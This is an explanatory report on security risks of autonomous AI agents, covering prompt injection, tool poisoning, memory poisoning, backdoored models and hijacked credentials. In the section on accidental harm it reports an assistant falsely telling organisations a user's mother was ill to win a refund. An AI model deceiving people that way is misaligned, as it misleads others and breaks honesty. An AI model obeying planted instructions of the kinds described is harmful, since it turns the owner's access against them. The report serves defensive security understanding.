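# Security risks of autonomous AI agents and the dual use of their abilities

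## What AI agents are and why their autonomy is worth money

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps on someone's behalf. A language model alone takes in and produces text, while an agent can also open files, search the web, send messages, run programs and spend money. Companies sell agents that write software, and since September 2026 millions of people have set up personal agents to deal with mail and shopping. Agents are useful because they can read, decide and act with little supervision, but this also makes them a security risk, since they can act for the wrong person or make mistakes while nobody is watching. Attackers can also use agents to break into other people's computers.

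AI agents have no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives a working description close to the one above in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). That description covers everything from a chat assistant that can run code to large groups of agents that pass work to each other.

### Paying an invoice, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small building firm tells an agent to sort the inbox every morning and pay any invoice that matches an order. The model can open the mailbox only through the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions.

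The harness first puts the owner's instructions, a list of the available tools and any notes from earlier days that seem relevant into one long text. The model reads this and replies with a short plan and a request to fetch the unread mail. A tool is any function that the model can request, such as searching the mailbox, looking up an order or making a payment. The harness checks that the agent has permission, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the text again, which now includes forty emails, and picks the next step.

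One of the forty is a bill for £480 from a timber merchant. The model requests the attachment, then the matching order from the accounting system, compares the amounts and requests a payment. The bank's reply reaches the model as more text. If the reply is an error message, the model can try something else, whereas an ordinary script would probably stop. The model repeats this loop of reading, planning, calling a tool and observing the result until it produces a final answer or the harness stops it.

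Two more parts of an agent matter for security: memory and credentials. Memory consists of notes the agent writes at the end of a run, for example that the timber merchant bills on the first of the month and uses a certain account number. The harness loads these notes on later mornings. Credentials are the passwords and keys that prove to a bank or mail service that a request comes from someone entitled to make it. The owner hands these over at the start, so the agent's payments look to the bank like the owner's.

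Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The maker of an accounting package, for example, can write one connector that any agent following the standard can use. Users can allow or refuse particular tools for a given task, though the Frontier Model Forum warns that this protection depends on how carefully people implement the standard.

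### How much to let an agent do alone

Autonomy is how much an agent can decide and do without a person approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a choice the developer makes, separate from how capable the model is. A highly capable agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy. The paper also separates autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could run all day unsupervised with little risk of hurting anyone.

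Their scale has five levels, which they name after the role left to the user. The idea is old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the scale for rating risk inside companies, traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled work under the sea. For the building firm's invoices, the five levels would look roughly like this:

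| The owner's role | How the invoices get paid | What the owner no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The owner runs the job and calls on the agent for single steps; it does nothing without a request or an approval | Look things up and type |
| Collaborator | Owner and agent draw up a plan and split the work; the owner can take over any part | Carry out the share handed to the agent |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks about preferences, such as whom to pay first | Plan, and do most of the work |
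| Approver | The agent comes back only when it is stuck, lacks a password or reaches an action that needs sign-off | Attend to routine decisions |
| Observer | The agent pays everything; the owner can read a log and use an off-switch | Be available at all |

An agent that needs approval for every step saves its owner effort but not much time, because the owner must stay at the screen. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* was a response to this complaint. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask for approval of every file change and command, so nobody could start a large task and walk away. Without that requirement, one person can run several agents at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a developer who runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when needed. He still returns to closer review when the work affects other teams.

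Business customers who switched to auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure warrants some caution because these customers chose to switch and may already have differed from the rest, and because a pull request doesn't necessarily lead to software that anyone wants.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much of this latitude people grant, using millions of interactions, all with the company's own models. In Claude Code, the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The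 experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that they had switched from checking in advance to monitoring the agent as it worked. These figures are already dated. For the model released in November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes engineering runs that last for days, with one lead agent coordinating hundreds of others.

A user in the approver role can also become a mere observer, a danger that Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping. Claude Code users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw, but most of the requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone is weak evidence of rubber stamping. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Refusals fell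 from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published the result to justify moving away from manual approval, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake, so people guarding their own code may well do better. But even if they refused three times as often, most of the dangerous commands would get through. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans have started in a mode where an automated check, instead of the user, vets each action.

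### What the work is worth, and who is buying

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) measures fairly directly what an agent's unsupervised work would sell for. It contains 240 freelance projects, most of them from people who work through the platform Upwork, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and input files and produces a finished product. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's version.

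The best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 managed it on 41.3% in November 2026. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%, so a large part of the rise came with a single release.

This does not mean that agents could take over 41.3% of freelance work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with people or physical labour. A buyer would also have to check the deliverables, most of which would fail, and checking eleven hours' worth of work takes time. Still, a year earlier agents produced almost no work worth checking.

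Agents doing the freelance projects in the index work from a folder of files, while personal agents work inside live accounts, which makes them more attractive to thieves. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced its agent, Muse, on 8 September in *Introducing Muse* (2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Sign-ups don't show how many people use Muse regularly, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects it to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps, as Bell reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (2026).

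OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its rival, Dots, later in September. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. They keep working after the user closes the app. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December the company extended them from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a user telling one to watch the internet bill and look for a better deal if the price goes up, and adds that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) notes that they can sign in to websites through a password manager. Purchases through ChatGPT's payment feature still need the user's approval.

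The things agents act on have changed. Almost half of the nearly one million tool calls Anthropic sampled for its February study were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, typically an email to a customer. A model labelled each call separately, without full information about what customers had built around it. The sample also predates Muse and Dots, which routinely send email and buy things.

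### The exposure that comes with each advantage

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can influence it or get something out of it. A bookkeeping program that reads one file on one computer has a small attack surface. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into perception, reasoning, memory and action, and argues that each adds its own attack surface. In the building firm's agent, the weak points are the features that the owner pays for.

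The agent saves time by reading everything that comes in, and anyone who knows the firm's address can send it something. The model receives this material in the same text as the owner's instructions, so a stranger can try prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for a mail agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them.

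The stranger in that example doesn't need a password, because the agent already has one. Security people call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority for them. The mail service can check that the credential is valid, but it can't check who originated the request. The usual precaution is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs. An agent that sorts mail doesn't need the bank login, and an agent that pays invoices could work from a fixed list of suppliers with a limit on each payment. This is less convenient, because people want agents largely for recurring chores, and access that expires after every task makes a daily chore tedious.

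Because the agent has memory, the owner doesn't have to explain the business again each morning, but one wrong note can do damage for months. If the agent records the wrong account number for the timber merchant, because a fraudster supplied it or the model misread a scan, it may pay the wrong account every month, even after the original email is gone.

The owner's absence is the selling point of the higher levels of autonomy, but it also adds risk. If a chatbot misreads an invoice, the person reading its answer may notice the mistake, whereas an agent sends the money and takes its next steps on the assumption that the payment was right. Feng and colleagues write that the number of possible attack surfaces grows with autonomy. This seems slightly off by their own distinction, since tools and credentials give an attacker more to target, while autonomy removes the person who might have caught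 the attack. In practice, greater autonomy and greater access come together. An agent that is supposed to work at three in the morning needs a stored password because nobody is awake to type it in.

### Hijacking, accidents and weapons

Things can go wrong with an agent in three different ways. In one, an attacker hijacks it and turns it against its owner, as with the forwarded mail.

An agent can also do harm when no attacker has tricked it. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes a test in which six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the claims deadline had passed. The testers intercepted all outgoing messages and simulated the replies. One assistant, running on Claude Fable 5.1, had an email account and access to private information about the user. It told five organisations that the user's mother was ill and falsely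 gave her illness as the reason for the late claim.

The owner can also be the attacker, using the agent as a weapon against other people's systems. Most of the precautions above don't help then, because the agent is doing what its owner wants. Least privilege, for example, depends on the owner wanting to limit the agent, and an owner who is breaking into a hospital network will give it every permission available. Someone else has to restrain the agent, such as the company that runs the model or the defenders of the network under attack.

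The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief counts hijacking and accidental harm as agent security and treats the use of agents in cyberattacks as a separate problem. That distinction is sensible for a firm deciding which permissions to grant. It is less clear for a victim, because an attacker who hijacks a capable coding agent inside a company gains a tool for cyberattacks that already has access to the company's systems.

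## How planted text takes control of an agent

An attacker may be able to hijack the building firm's agent with just an email that contains planted instructions, without breaking into anything. This is possible because of how a language model takes in text.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each step, the harness assembles a text that includes the forty emails and passes it to the model as a single sequence of tokens. The model predicts the next token, adds it to the end and predicts again, until it has produced an answer or a request for a tool. No separate mechanism identifies the owner's words as commands and the emails as material to work on.

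Developers can try to teach the model to distinguish its owner's instructions from text in an email. They can put markers around each email, or train the model to give the owner's instructions priority. Both make the model less likely to obey a stranger, but the model learns only a tendency, and unusual wording may get around it.

Even a person would have some trouble deciding which requests in an email to act on. An invoice is a request for money, and the timber merchant's email may also ask the firm to quote a reference number or confirm a delivery date. The owner wants the agent to act on these requests. An agent that ignored every instruction in an email would be safe from this attack but of little use for handling email.

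Jonathan Cefalu, of the security company Preamble, reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022. It became widely known that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Goodside asked the model to translate a passage into French. The passage contained a request to write a taunt instead, and GPT-3 wrote the taunt. Goodside then added a warning that the passage might contain such tricks, but GPT-3 still wrote the taunt. The day after Goodside posted the examples, the programmer Simon Willison popularised the name prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

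The early attacks were mostly pranks. Later that week a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president. But Willison was already worried, and wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat the standard attacks on websites but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

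### Why the repair for databases does not carry over

Willison took the name from SQL injection, one of those standard attacks. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written website pastes the name a visitor types into a form straight into an SQL command that looks up that name. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can end the lookup early and add another command, such as one that deletes the list of users. The database runs both commands because the website sends them as a single string, with nothing to mark which part the visitor wrote.

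Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank. The database takes instructions only from the command and treats the visitor's text as a name to look up, even if it looks like SQL.

Willison hoped for something similar, a way to call GPT-3 with the instructions in one field and the data in another. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields, and text in the data field could still take it over. By April 2023, Willison had added a note that this fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models currently work. Separate fields protect a database because it handles commands and values differently, but a language model processes both fields the same way, as tokens from which it predicts what comes next.

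In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, one of the centre's technical directors, worries in it that web developers will hear the word "injection" and expect the kind of fix they already know. Even with a fix available, SQL injection lasted for years. Attackers first described it in the 1990s, it peaked around 2010, and it became rare only after a decade of break-ins had led to better defaults. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Blocking known phrases does little to prevent it, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

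David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy instead. A programmer can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose request it is carrying out. But a language model is "inherently confusable", so the people who build on it have to limit the damage it can do when it gets confused. If they can't tolerate the remaining risk, they may have to do the job without a language model. Google's security staff have reached much the same view. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem to solve and move on from. These judgements are about current models. No model on sale has a real boundary between instructions and data, though nobody has shown that such a model is impossible.

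### Strangers' text and working tools

In Goodside's examples, the attacker was also the user, and the worst they could do was embarrass the product's developer. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that the attacker could be someone other than the user. Chatbots had begun to look things up, so they read pages written by strangers. If a stranger put instructions on a page, the chatbot might follow them while answering an innocent user. Greshake and colleagues named this indirect prompt injection.

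Researchers tested planted text on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page the user had open in the browser. Hidden text on the page could steer the chatbot's answers. The researchers also attacked code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. An attacker could leave the text on a website for a model to find, or email it to the victim. The attacker might not have to plan the attack in detail, because the model, given only a goal, sometimes worked out how to persuade the user.

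Indirect injection usually makes the user a victim, unlike jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and talks a model out of its own safety rules. People often call both "prompt injection", and Willison complains that developers then dismiss prompt injection because they don't much care whether a chatbot can embarrass the company that made it.

Tools made planted instructions more dangerous. If an instruction to treat a false invoice as approved fools a chatbot, the owner gets a wrong summary and may still catch the error, whereas an agent with a payment tool would already have paid the invoice.

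David C therefore recommends assuming that an attacker who gets text in front of the model has direct access to all its tools. Models ignore many planted instructions, so this overstates the risk from any one email, but it is a sensible assumption when deciding which tools to connect because the attacker can keep sending emails. The Frontier Model Forum also says that the damage depends on what the agent can access. An injection that achieves little in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, could expose data or change whole systems if the agent can open every file and use stored passwords.

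### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) proposes that an agent is open to data theft when it has three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Untrusted content means any text or image that an attacker could have influenced.

The mail agent from the Frontier Model Forum's example has all of them. It reads the stranger's email, searches the inbox as the hidden instructions direct and sends what it finds to the attacker. Every step uses an ability that the owner granted for good reasons. The Forum suggests a restriction for each part of the trifecta:

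| What the theft requires | How the mail agent has it | What would take it away | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It reads mail from anyone | Letting it process only mail from trusted senders | Help with enquiries from new customers |
| Private data | It can search the whole inbox | Limiting which parts of the inbox it can open | Answers that depend on the other messages |
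| A way out | It can write to anyone | Letting it write only to approved recipients | Automatic replies to new people |

Any one of these restrictions would stop this theft. If the agent never reads the stranger's email, it never receives the instructions. If it receives them but can't open the sensitive messages, it has nothing worth forwarding. And if it can send email only to the firm's accountant, the attacker gets nothing even when the agent has collected every message in the inbox.

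These restrictions tend to fail in practice. A thief may control a trusted supplier's account. Blocking every way for data to leave is especially hard because email is only one of many, and Willison calls the possibilities almost limitless. An agent that can open a web page can pass on a stolen password by including it in the address it requests. It can also put the password in the address of an image it loads or a link it shows the user to click.

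Users can also easily assemble the trifecta by accident. The Model Context Protocol encourages people to combine connectors from different makers, and a user may add one that reads private files and another that browses the web without noticing what the two can do together. Sometimes a single connector is enough. Willison gives the example of the official connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It could read both private code and public comments, which anyone can write, and it could publish changes that exposed the private code.

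Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's mail and documents, had a flaw of this kind called EchoLeak. Security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker could send someone in the company a specially written email, and Copilot could then leak sensitive information without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft had patched the flaw in May and knew of no customer it had harmed.

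Copilot is one of seventeen products and features that Willison lists as having had such holes since April 2023, from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Slack and others. The makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This is good evidence that the trifecta is a useful guide to repairs. But the models may have kept acting on planted text after the repairs, with one fewer way to do harm. People who connect tools themselves at home have no vendor to make such repairs for them.

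The trifecta covers only data theft, but an agent can do plenty of harm in other ways. If the building firm's agent can delete orders or change the bank details on file, an instruction planted in untrusted content can make it do so, even if the agent has no access to private data and no way to send data out. A later guideline, the Rule of Two, covers such changes as well as theft.

### Signs of real attacks in 2026

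Security researchers, who had good reason to look, found the vulnerabilities in Copilot and GitHub's connector. There is much less evidence that criminals are using prompt injection.

Advertising networks use AI to screen submitted adverts. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page with hidden text meant to persuade such a system to approve it. This attack also falls outside the trifecta, because the scammer only wanted a wrong decision and didn't need to steal anything from the reviewer.

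In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion public web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and from two services that scan the internet for connected machines. The search produced 31,206 matches. About half were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection, which left 15,387 confirmed cases.

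The cases from Common Crawl sat on only 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Few of the cases look like crime. The largest group, with 8,894 cases, was meant to make the model reading the page produce garbage or otherwise malfunction. Thousands more came from site owners who wanted to protect their content or detect bots. Another 1,521 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, for instance by asking for a positive review, and 48 of those promoted a job candidate. Only 13 of the more than fifteen thousand cases were meant to extract information. Nine of those asked for the model's hidden instructions, and the other four were aimed at secrets such as passwords.

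Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted text worked by having 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page in four formats. Small models reading plain text did worst, following the injection in 8% of trials. Plain text lacks the formatting that shows a passage was hidden from human readers. Commercial models followed 0.6% of the injections across all formats. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it. The models had no tools and most of the injections were crude, so these rates are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do to a working agent.

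Google ran a similar search on several editions of the same archive and published the results in April 2026. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's researchers found only a few attempts to steal data, and the example they describe was a website author's experiment. They also found instructions to delete all the files on a user's machine, though they thought this attack was unlikely to succeed. They saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

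Both searches used Common Crawl, which leaves out email, most social media and everything behind a login. A criminal who wants the building firm's money would email the firm, and neither search would find that message. A malicious website can also show its planted text only to AI agents and give an archive's crawler a clean page. The searches therefore provide a minimum count of injections on the open web and almost no information about targeted attacks.

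Security companies can see some of the private traffic, because customers run their prompts through the companies' filters. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of long malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of everything the company observed, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. A promotional page, Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026), presents this in a headline as a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injections in three months.

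The headline goes beyond what Check Point measured. It found a fivefold rise in detections of long texts and inferred that many were indirect injections, because those tend to arrive inside web pages and documents, whereas a jailbreak attempt is often a line or two that a user types. The inference is reasonable, but other factors could also explain the rise. Check Point notes that companies were feeding more long documents to AI over the same period as they adopted agents, which would increase detections even if attackers were trying no harder than before. A long document also gives a filter more chances to raise a false alarm. The rise probably reflects some growth in real attacks, but how much is unknown.

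Counts of detected injections also leave out the cases that matter most, because an attack that gets past a filter may never be recorded, while one that is caught has usually been stopped before it does harm. Detections can also include security staff testing their own systems. The counts can show that people are attempting injections, perhaps more often than before, but they can't show how many agents were hijacked or how much anyone lost.

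Criminals have begun to sell tools for planting such text. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described adverts for them on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. One of the PDFs raised no warnings on a large virus-scanning service, because it contained nothing harmful apart from the planted sentence. The calendar invitations are more worrying because some calendars add them before the user accepts, so an agent that summarises the day's meetings may read the planted text without the user having done anything. Check Point Research describes a controlled test in which one malicious invitation led Comet, an AI-powered browser, to hand over a user's saved passwords.

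An advert for a tool is weaker evidence than a buyer or a victim, because it shows only that somebody hopes to sell the tool. Criminals have overpromised on AI before. According to Check Point Research, WormGPT and similar chatbots, sold as AI without safety rules, lost their following once buyers found them technically weak. Proofpoint also doubted whether an agent would act on the text in one of the PDFs.

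Proofpoint concludes that most reports of prompt injection still come from researchers and that most criminals haven't changed their methods, probably because tricking people works well enough. That explanation fits the searches of the web, which found almost nobody trying to steal anything. All these observations predate the launch of Muse and Dots in September 2026, and the explanation may not hold for long.

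## How tools, memory and other agents spread a compromise

When the building firm's agent obeys a planted email, the damage may continue after that morning's run, even if someone deletes the email. The agent may have installed an add-on, written a false note, given a stranger access to an account or passed the instruction to another agent.

Many of the experiments on how a compromise spreads use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer and can work with files, email, calendars and the command line. It can also extend itself by installing add-ons from strangers or rewriting its own code. By May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026). Its popularity, its open code and the number of things a single installation can reach made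 it an obvious test case. Its public record listed more than 100 vulnerabilities by late April, five of them critical, though the total is partly due to how many people were looking for them.

### Tools and skills

OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are written instructions for a job, often with programs attached. They save the owner from writing code or explaining the job. Online marketplaces offer more than a million skills.

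A malicious skill can do harm in two ways. Its attached program can run on the owner's computer like any other malware, and its description can steer the agent as a planted email does. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) describes this second method as tool poisoning. The model reads the descriptions of its tools to decide which one to use, so a poisoned description can influence the agent before it calls the tool, and someone who checks only the program's code would miss the poisoned description.

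Pirch and colleagues report that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026, though this count doesn't show how many people installed them. A malicious skill can act for as long as it stays installed, and its program may leave something behind after the owner removes the skill.

Checking a tool once isn't enough, because its maker can change it after the owner has approved it. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* (July 2026) tracked 2,517 live connectors for about six weeks, during which 931 (37%) changed. Twenty-one read-only connectors gained the ability to create, edit or delete data, and 283 connectors began adding their own instructions to the model's text. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24.

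These changes look like ordinary product updates, but users rarely had to approve the connector again, so a hostile maker could introduce harmful changes the same way. PromptArmor, which sells a service that monitors such changes, does not report any response from OpenAI or Anthropic.

A coding agent can acquire a hostile tool that nobody chose to install. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) describes a flaw that researchers at the security company Intezer found in Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Hidden text on a web page could make Kiro edit its own list of MCP servers, the programs that supply it with tools, and start one that the attacker controlled and that ran with the developer's privileges. Amazon has fixed the flaw. Adversa AI lists the case as an incident but describes no victim. The case shows how one prompt injection can compromise an agent's source of tools, after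 which the attacker no longer needs the web page.

The model is also a component that somebody else supplies. In another of the July findings, Katie Paxton-Fear put a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can use later, into an open-weight model. According to ThreatCluster (2026), this took ten malicious training examples and less than $100, and the altered model could run an attacker's code. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports a similar demonstration. After at most a few hours of training on one graphics chip, its altered models put malicious code into every change they made to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

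Neither demonstration shows that anyone has used such a model by mistake. However, a vendor cannot fix the altered copy with an update, because it is a separate file that a stranger uploaded. The hosting site can remove it, but only after someone notices the problem, and copies already downloaded will keep working.

### Memory

Memory saves users from having to repeat themselves, but a false note can stay in memory after the email that planted it is gone. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in July with an attack they call MemGhost, in which the attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. The attack counted as a success only if the agent stored a false memory, gave no sign of it in its reply to the user, and acted differently in a later session because of it.

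The researchers trained a model to write such emails by trying them on their own copy of a typical agent. In tests on 56 new cases, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and running Sonnet 4.6. According to the newsletter openmatter, the false memory in one case was that the user's daily limit on a payment service had risen to $10,000. A filter designed to catch poisoned emails missed more than nine in ten.

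OpenClaw responded that the test had not used its recommended method of isolating mail. That is a fair objection to treating 87.5% as the risk for a careful user, though many people never change the default settings. Both models are also several releases old. The researchers' assumption that users don't read their agent's memory files seems reasonable.

A poisoned memory lasts at least until someone finds it. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) measured how often a planted trigger, a pattern that sets off hidden behaviour, persisted through an agent's later steps. With a GPT model, triggers persisted in 78% of attacks on memory, 60% on tools and 44% on planning.

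Deleting the false note may not be enough either. If the building firm's agent has stored a fraudster's account number, it may since have copied the number into a supplier list and a payment schedule, and the owner would have to find every copy. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 683 papers for *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* and found little evidence on repairs of this kind. Most of the papers are about keeping bad information out or stopping the agent from acting on it. Recovery is harder to prove than an attack, which only has to succeed once, because researchers must check everywhere the information might resurface.

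There is some evidence of memory poisoning outside the laboratory. According to Automation Switch, Microsoft saw 50 distinct attempts over 60 days in early 2026. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, which suggests the motive was marketing more than theft. Reed's *Two Weeks, Seven Attacks* also describes a flaw in Claude Code's memory that Cisco found and Anthropic has patched.

### The owner's credentials

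An agent that can use its owner's accounts saves the owner from signing in for every task, but anyone who hijacks the agent gets the same access. CTech reports a demonstration by the security company Zenity in which a malicious email made Claude's browser agent extract data from Gmail and share the user's Google Drive with the attacker.

Another July finding concerned the same product, Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that works in accounts the user has already signed in to. In April the security company LayerX had found that other extensions could give it orders. Anthropic responded in May by limiting such requests to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's mail, calendar or latest document. Manifold Security then found that the extension started these tasks on a click without checking that a person had made it, so another extension could fake the click.

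The restriction helped because an attacker had to choose from the nine tasks instead of writing the instructions. In the default mode, the user also had to approve the task, though few testers in Anthropic's coding study refused even a plainly dangerous request. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran immediately.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the July version of the extension and found the flaw still unpatched as of 14 July. The same weakness affects other companies' products. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes September research in which rogue extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude's.

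How long the attacker keeps this access depends on what the agent gave away. A hijacked session may end when the user closes the browser, but a shared folder stays shared until somebody notices. Coding agents can also give away passwords and keys, which work until the owner replaces them. Reed describes three agents, including Claude Code and GitHub's own, that had access to such secrets and treated strangers' comments on GitHub as instructions. Adversa AI describes a flaw in ChatGPT's business tools through which one phishing link could create a new agent under the attacker's control, with the victim's connectors attached and approvals turned off. The new agent checked the attacker's inbox every five minutes.

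### Messages from other agents

Several agents can finish a large job faster by dividing it up, and they work best if they don't question every message from each other. An attacker who controls one agent can use that trust to reach others that never saw the planted text. A compromised agent that reads the building firm's mail but has no access to the bank may still be able to ask the agent that does.

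Adversa AI summarises a study in which agents carried out harmful tasks when the request said that another agent had already approved them. An attacker can easily write such a claim, and the receiving agent may have no way to check it. The effect could last longer among several agents than in a single one, because an agent that has been cleaned up can receive the false message again from another that still has it in memory.

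*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study described by Galileo Research (2026), gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, command-line access and a shared chat server. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for fourteen days, some as ordinary users and some as attackers. The study documented ten classes of vulnerability. It shows that such failures happen, but six agents are too few to show how common they are.

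The longer lists of dangers are mostly theoretical. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats, including malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent. An AI model proposed the threats and an expert reviewed them, so the list describes what might go wrong, not observed incidents. There is less evidence for this channel than for the other three.

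### Sixteen attacks on four agents

In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues tested how well agents contain an attack. They assumed that an attacker can make the model do anything, and asked whether the software around it would prevent the harm. Operating systems have to meet a similar standard, since any user may be tricked into running malware.

Researchers compared OpenClaw with three popular alternatives. IronClaw is a rewrite that puts security first, Nanobot has a deliberately small core, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which they reset before every test. They tried sixteen attacks, using either a malicious skill or messages from someone allowed to talk to the agent, and a monitor in the operating system recorded what the agent did. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries, so the results show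 which vulnerabilities exist but not how reliably an attacker could use them.

| Target of the attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and downloaded code (2 attacks) | 2 | 0 (1 not applicable) | 2 | 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory (5) | 5 | 3 (2 not applicable) | 3 | 5 |
| The computer and the agent's own files (5) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
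| Logs and security checks (2) | 2 | 1 (1 not applicable) | 0 (1 not applicable) | 2 |
| Successful attacks, of 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Seven attacks succeeded against IronClaw and seven against Nanobot. But IronClaw lacked the features that four of the attacks needed, so only 12 applied to it, compared with 15 for Nanobot. Nanobot's result also depends on a sandbox that is off by default and that the researchers turned on.

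Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a user obtained another user's secret from the agent. In the other, the agent sent a message to a person the attacker chose.

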